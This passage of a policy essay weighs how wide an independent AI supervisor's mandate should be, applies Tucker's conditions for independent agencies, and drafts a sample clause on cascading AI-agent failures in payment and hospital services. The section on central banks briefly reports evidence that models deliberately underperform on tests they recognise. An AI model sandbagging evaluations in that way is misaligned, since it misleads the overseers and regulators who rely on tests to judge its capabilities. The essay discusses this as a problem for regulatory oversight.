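A supervisor with a narrow mandate also depends on other regulators to handle what falls outside it. The Tony Blair Institute noted that the British government had set aside £400 million for its AI Safety Institute until the end of the decade, but only £10 million to start building up existing regulators' capabilities. If the new supervisor gets most of the money, the work left to other regulators may not get done.

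### The case for a wide mandate

Lawmakers cannot predict every way AI agents will interact in five years. A supervisor whose mandate covered only today's dangers might see a new one develop and have no legal power to act, much as Britain's financial authorities did before 2008.

Existing regulators also see only parts of the problem. Reed and colleagues describe an EU bank that uses AI for credit scoring and must comply with data protection, AI, financial, consumer credit and equality laws that do not fit together. Harm may result from the combined choices of the model's developer, the firm that adapted the model and the bank, even if each choice was reasonable. *From Turing to Tomorrow* warns that AI agents could create a loophole that leaves nobody legally accountable, and suggests wider powers for existing regulators or a single legal framework across sectors. Brookings' *Artificial intelligence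 is another reason for a new digital agency* argues that decisions by separate agencies do not add up to a national policy.

Public trust is also an argument for a broader mandate. In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a standards body modelled on FINRA that would test advanced models for dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive capabilities. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy (2026), in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, reply that people will not trust a body that examines what companies and security agencies fear but ignores jobs, privacy and inequality.

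The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio told a Canadian parliamentary committee that there was good reason to make sure the AI regulator would not be "under a single mission", according to openparliament.ca. He was referring to the mission of the ministry that would house the regulator, not calling for a wide mandate. Canada's innovation ministry exists to promote growth through technology, and he wanted the regulator to be able to consider harms and national security as well. Placing a supervisor with a single safety objective outside that ministry would address much of his concern, which also applies to the American bills that would put an AI regulator inside the Commerce Department.

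As in the case of Britain's Financial Policy Committee, these arguments support letting the supervisor monitor a wide range of effects more than giving it a wide set of goals. Nguyen and colleagues themselves ask for protected funding to evaluate effects on society, and an agency can evaluate those effects without any power over wages or inequality. A wider mandate would also create practical difficulties. The AI Now Institute points out that legislators would have to define a new agency's boundaries and might have to move duties away from existing agencies.

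### Tucker's seven conditions applied to AI

Tucker wrote his conditions for independent agencies in general. The table applies them to five objectives a legislature might give an AI supervisor, and its entries are inferences, not Tucker's own verdicts.

| Condition | Cascading failures among agents | Catastrophic misuse | Job losses | Unfair treatment | Market concentration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
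| Legislators can specify the goal | Yes, for named services | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| Settled preferences about a major cost | Mostly | Yes | No | Partly | Partly |
| Government has trouble committing itself | Probably | Probably | Little sign | Partly | Yes |
| Reliable tools and outside experts | Not yet | Partly | No | Partly | Yes |
| No big choices about distribution or values | Mostly | Mostly | No | No | No |
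| Legislature can oversee the work | Yes, with regular tests | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Esteem can hold officials to the goal | Probably | Partly | Partly | Partly | Probably |

No objective passes every test. Preventing cascading failures comes closest, provided that the law names the services that must keep running. "Prevent AI cascades" is too vague, but anyone can check whether card payments resumed within four hours. This objective is weakest on tools, because nobody has shown how much limiting shared models reduces the risk of cascades.

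Almost everyone wants to prevent a terrorist from using AI to make a biological weapon, so preventing catastrophic misuse easily passes the test of settled preferences. But a supervisor's work on it is harder to oversee, because disasters are rare and publishing detailed test results could help an attacker. Tucker's slides, *Unelected Power*, call bank supervision a "trust us" regime because supervisors say they cannot publish the state of a firm, so nobody can hold them to account until the firm fails. An AI supervisor trying to prevent catastrophic misuse would have the same problem unless a few legislators could read its secret findings.

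Job losses are easy to measure, and a supervisor could publish the number every month. But the possible remedies include taxes, benefits, retraining and slower adoption of AI, and each makes some people better off at others' expense. Tucker gives tax and social security as his examples of policy that elected politicians should control.

Unfair treatment fails for a related reason. Suppose 100 people from each of two groups apply for a loan, and 80 in the first group and 60 in the second would repay. A lender that could perfectly predict who would repay would approve 80 percent of the first group and 60 percent of the second. To approve 70 percent of each, it would have to refuse ten people in the first group who would repay and lend to ten in the second who would not. People disagree about which result is fairer, and better technology will not settle that disagreement.

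Regulators have well-tested tools for dealing with market concentration, but they need a clear goal when using them. Tucker objects that American competition law has very vague goals and that judges, not elected politicians, changed its direction by adopting the Chicago School's approach. A supervisor told to prevent "excessive concentration" in AI could likewise change the direction of policy on its own. Concentration is also a different problem from shared failure, since five rival developers may all depend on the same faulty software component, and customers of a single dominant developer may have good backups.

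An objective that fails these tests may still need strict regulation, but the officials who pursue it should have less protection from politics. In his slides, Tucker calls political control of a task that cannot meet his principles "sensible". A legislature could tax automation or ban a hiring tool, and elected politicians would answer for the decision. Courts could continue to enforce discrimination law, and competition authorities could break up a company.

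Falling short on one condition does not necessarily rule out delegation either. According to The American Interest's review of *Unelected Power*, Tucker admits that legislators almost never specify goals clearly. It would be consistent with his approach to give a supervisor limited powers over cascades now and reconsider once the tools have a track record.

### Where the comparison with central banks weakens

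The case for central bank independence is that governments are tempted to break their own promises. Much of the evidence about AI concerns a different problem, competition between companies. Lawfare explains that a developer that spends longer on safety releases its models later and may lose customers and investors. It reports that OpenAI responded to this pressure by cutting its testing time before release. A law that binds all developers can fix this problem without an independent agency.

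Independence is worth having only if the government will also be tempted to relax the law. That temptation is plausible when AI brings investment, tax revenue and an advantage over foreign rivals. But a new government may repeal AI rules simply because it disagrees with them, and voters are entitled to expect that. The argument for independence is therefore weaker for AI rules than for interest rates.

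Central banks also have generations of experience with interest rates, whereas Nguyen and colleagues say there is "no settled science of frontier assessment". Tests stop being informative once models reach the maximum score, and a model may change between tests. Mehta cites evidence that models can deliberately underperform on tests they recognise. Nguyen and colleagues would therefore certify a company's processes and continuous monitoring rather than one version of a model.

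Public preferences are less settled than polls suggest. Lawfare reports that 80 percent of American adults want the government to regulate AI safety even if progress slows. But according to the Technology Policy Institute's *AI Governance* (2026), different communities use "AI safety" in at least four senses, so people who support regulating it may want quite different things from a regulator.

AI also changes faster than rules do. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) expects that a new American agency could take years to set up. The agency would then normally have to publish draft rules for comment and send the most important to a White House office for review. If the computing power needed for a given capability halves every year and a rule takes three years to write, the rule's computing threshold will be eight times too high by the time it applies.

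Mehta acknowledges other gaps in the analogy. AI capability doesn't appear on a balance sheet that an accountant can check, and there is no market where investors continuously reprice the danger. If banks' buffers fail, a central bank can lend huge sums to stop a panic, but nobody has an equivalent tool for a misaligned AI system that has already spread. Precautions are therefore more important for AI, although the methods for choosing them are less reliable.

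In the United States, *Trump v. Slaughter* also makes independence harder to arrange. In *How Trump v. Slaughter Strengthens the Case for Third-Party AI Regulation*, Wilf-Townsend (2026) suggests using outside auditors, supervised by a federal agency, as a partial substitute. How companies pay the auditors would matter a great deal. He cites a study in Gujarat, India, in which auditors chosen and paid by the firms they inspected systematically underreported pollution. When researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them fixed fees from a common pool and monitored them better, the reports became more accurate and pollution fell.

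### A sample clause

An invented clause makes the choices concrete. It covers shared failures in essential services and leaves the licensing of individual models to other bodies.

1. **Primary objective.** The supervisor must ensure that every service listed in the schedule keeps running, within the limits given there, if an AI model fails or AI agents disrupt one another.
2. **Standard.** Once a year, providers of a listed service must run it with their main AI model switched off. Providers that use the same model must do this at the same time. The supervisor must publish how much of the service continued and how long the rest took to return.
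3. **Secondary duties, in order.** If two measures meet the primary objective equally well, the supervisor must choose the one that does more to prevent catastrophic misuse. If they are still equal, it must choose the one that costs users less.
4. **Excluded matters.** The supervisor may not use its powers in order to change employment, wages, market shares, the treatment of social groups or lawful speech.
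5. **Powers.** The supervisor may demand information, limit a listed service's dependence on one model, and bar agents in that service from specified irreversible actions. Emergency orders lapse after 30 days unless the legislature renews them.
6. **Risks outside the mandate.** The supervisor may study any AI risk. If it finds a serious one that it cannot act on, it must tell the legislature within 14 days, and the responsible minister must reply within a further 30. A report creates no new power.
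7. **Review.** Every two years the legislature must hear an independent assessment, vote on the schedule, and consider whether the objective is still the right one.

The schedule might require 70 percent of card payments to continue immediately and the rest to return within four hours. Suppose four companies handle 40, 30, 20 and 10 percent of payments, and the three largest use the same model. If that model fails and nobody has a backup, only 10 percent of payments continue. If the largest company had already moved to a different model, 50 percent continue, which is too few. But if each of the three keeps a backup that can handle three-quarters of its normal volume without AI, 77.5 percent continue, which is enough. Under the law, companies can choose the cheapest way to meet the requirement.

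The primary objective adapts Tucker's approach to finance. Tucker notes in his slides that nobody has proposed a monitorable objective for managing the credit cycle, so he would have officials keep core financial services running under stress. Under the clause, the supervisor likewise would not have to manage the speed of AI progress. Mehta would tighten controls when capabilities advance quickly, but legislators would find it hard to tell whether officials had judged the speed correctly. A limit on interruptions would also stay relevant longer than a computing threshold, because people will need working payments whichever model runs them.

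Other parts also draw on central banks' experience, so they are inferences about what might work for AI. The 30-day limit responds to emergency bond-buying programmes that lasted for years. The ranked duties stop the supervisor from accepting more payment failures to lower costs, although the schedule would have to define "equally well", perhaps as results within two percentage points in the annual test. The exclusions restrict the supervisor's purposes, since any limit on shared models will change some company's market share. Legislators could check those purposes with the test used for interest rate decisions, by imagining the winners and losers swapped.

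The annual test has a serious gap because switching a model off shows what happens when agents stop, but not what happens when they keep running and do harm together. To test for that, the supervisor would need simulations like the proposed AI stress test, and outsiders would have to trust more of its assumptions. The supervisor should publish the two kinds of result separately, so that a good score on the shutdown test does not hide a poor one in the simulations.

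### Trying the clause on an unforeseen risk

Suppose that in 2030 most companies' AI purchasing agents check a shared rating service before they buy anything. An attacker plants false reports of fraud about several hundred suppliers, and agents across the country stop ordering from them within minutes. None of the models has failed, and legislators hadn't thought of such a service when they passed the law creating the supervisor.

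Some of the suppliers make drugs for hospitals. If hospital care is on the schedule, the supervisor can order hospitals' agents to ignore the ratings for 30 days. It can do this even though the cause is new, because its objective is to protect the service whenever agents disrupt one another.

Most of the other suppliers are small furniture makers, which the schedule does not cover. The supervisor has to report the problem and wait for a minister, who may take up to 44 days from the discovery to reply. Some of the firms could go bankrupt in that time. A supervisor with a mandate to prevent "serious harm to society from AI" could have stepped in on the first day. But that mandate would also let it decide which industries deserve protection, or suspend a purchasing system for putting sales staff out of work.

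The delay would be much harder to defend if the unforeseen harm were deadly and irreversible. Legislators could let a minister add a service to the schedule for 30 days, after which it would lapse unless the legislature voted to keep it. This follows Tucker's rule that only elected politicians may extend an agency's powers in an emergency. Even that could be too slow for a disaster that unfolds in minutes, so the supervisor's freedom to study any risk matters more. The supervisor could have noticed a year earlier that thousands of companies relied on one rating service, and told legislators while there was still time to require a second source.
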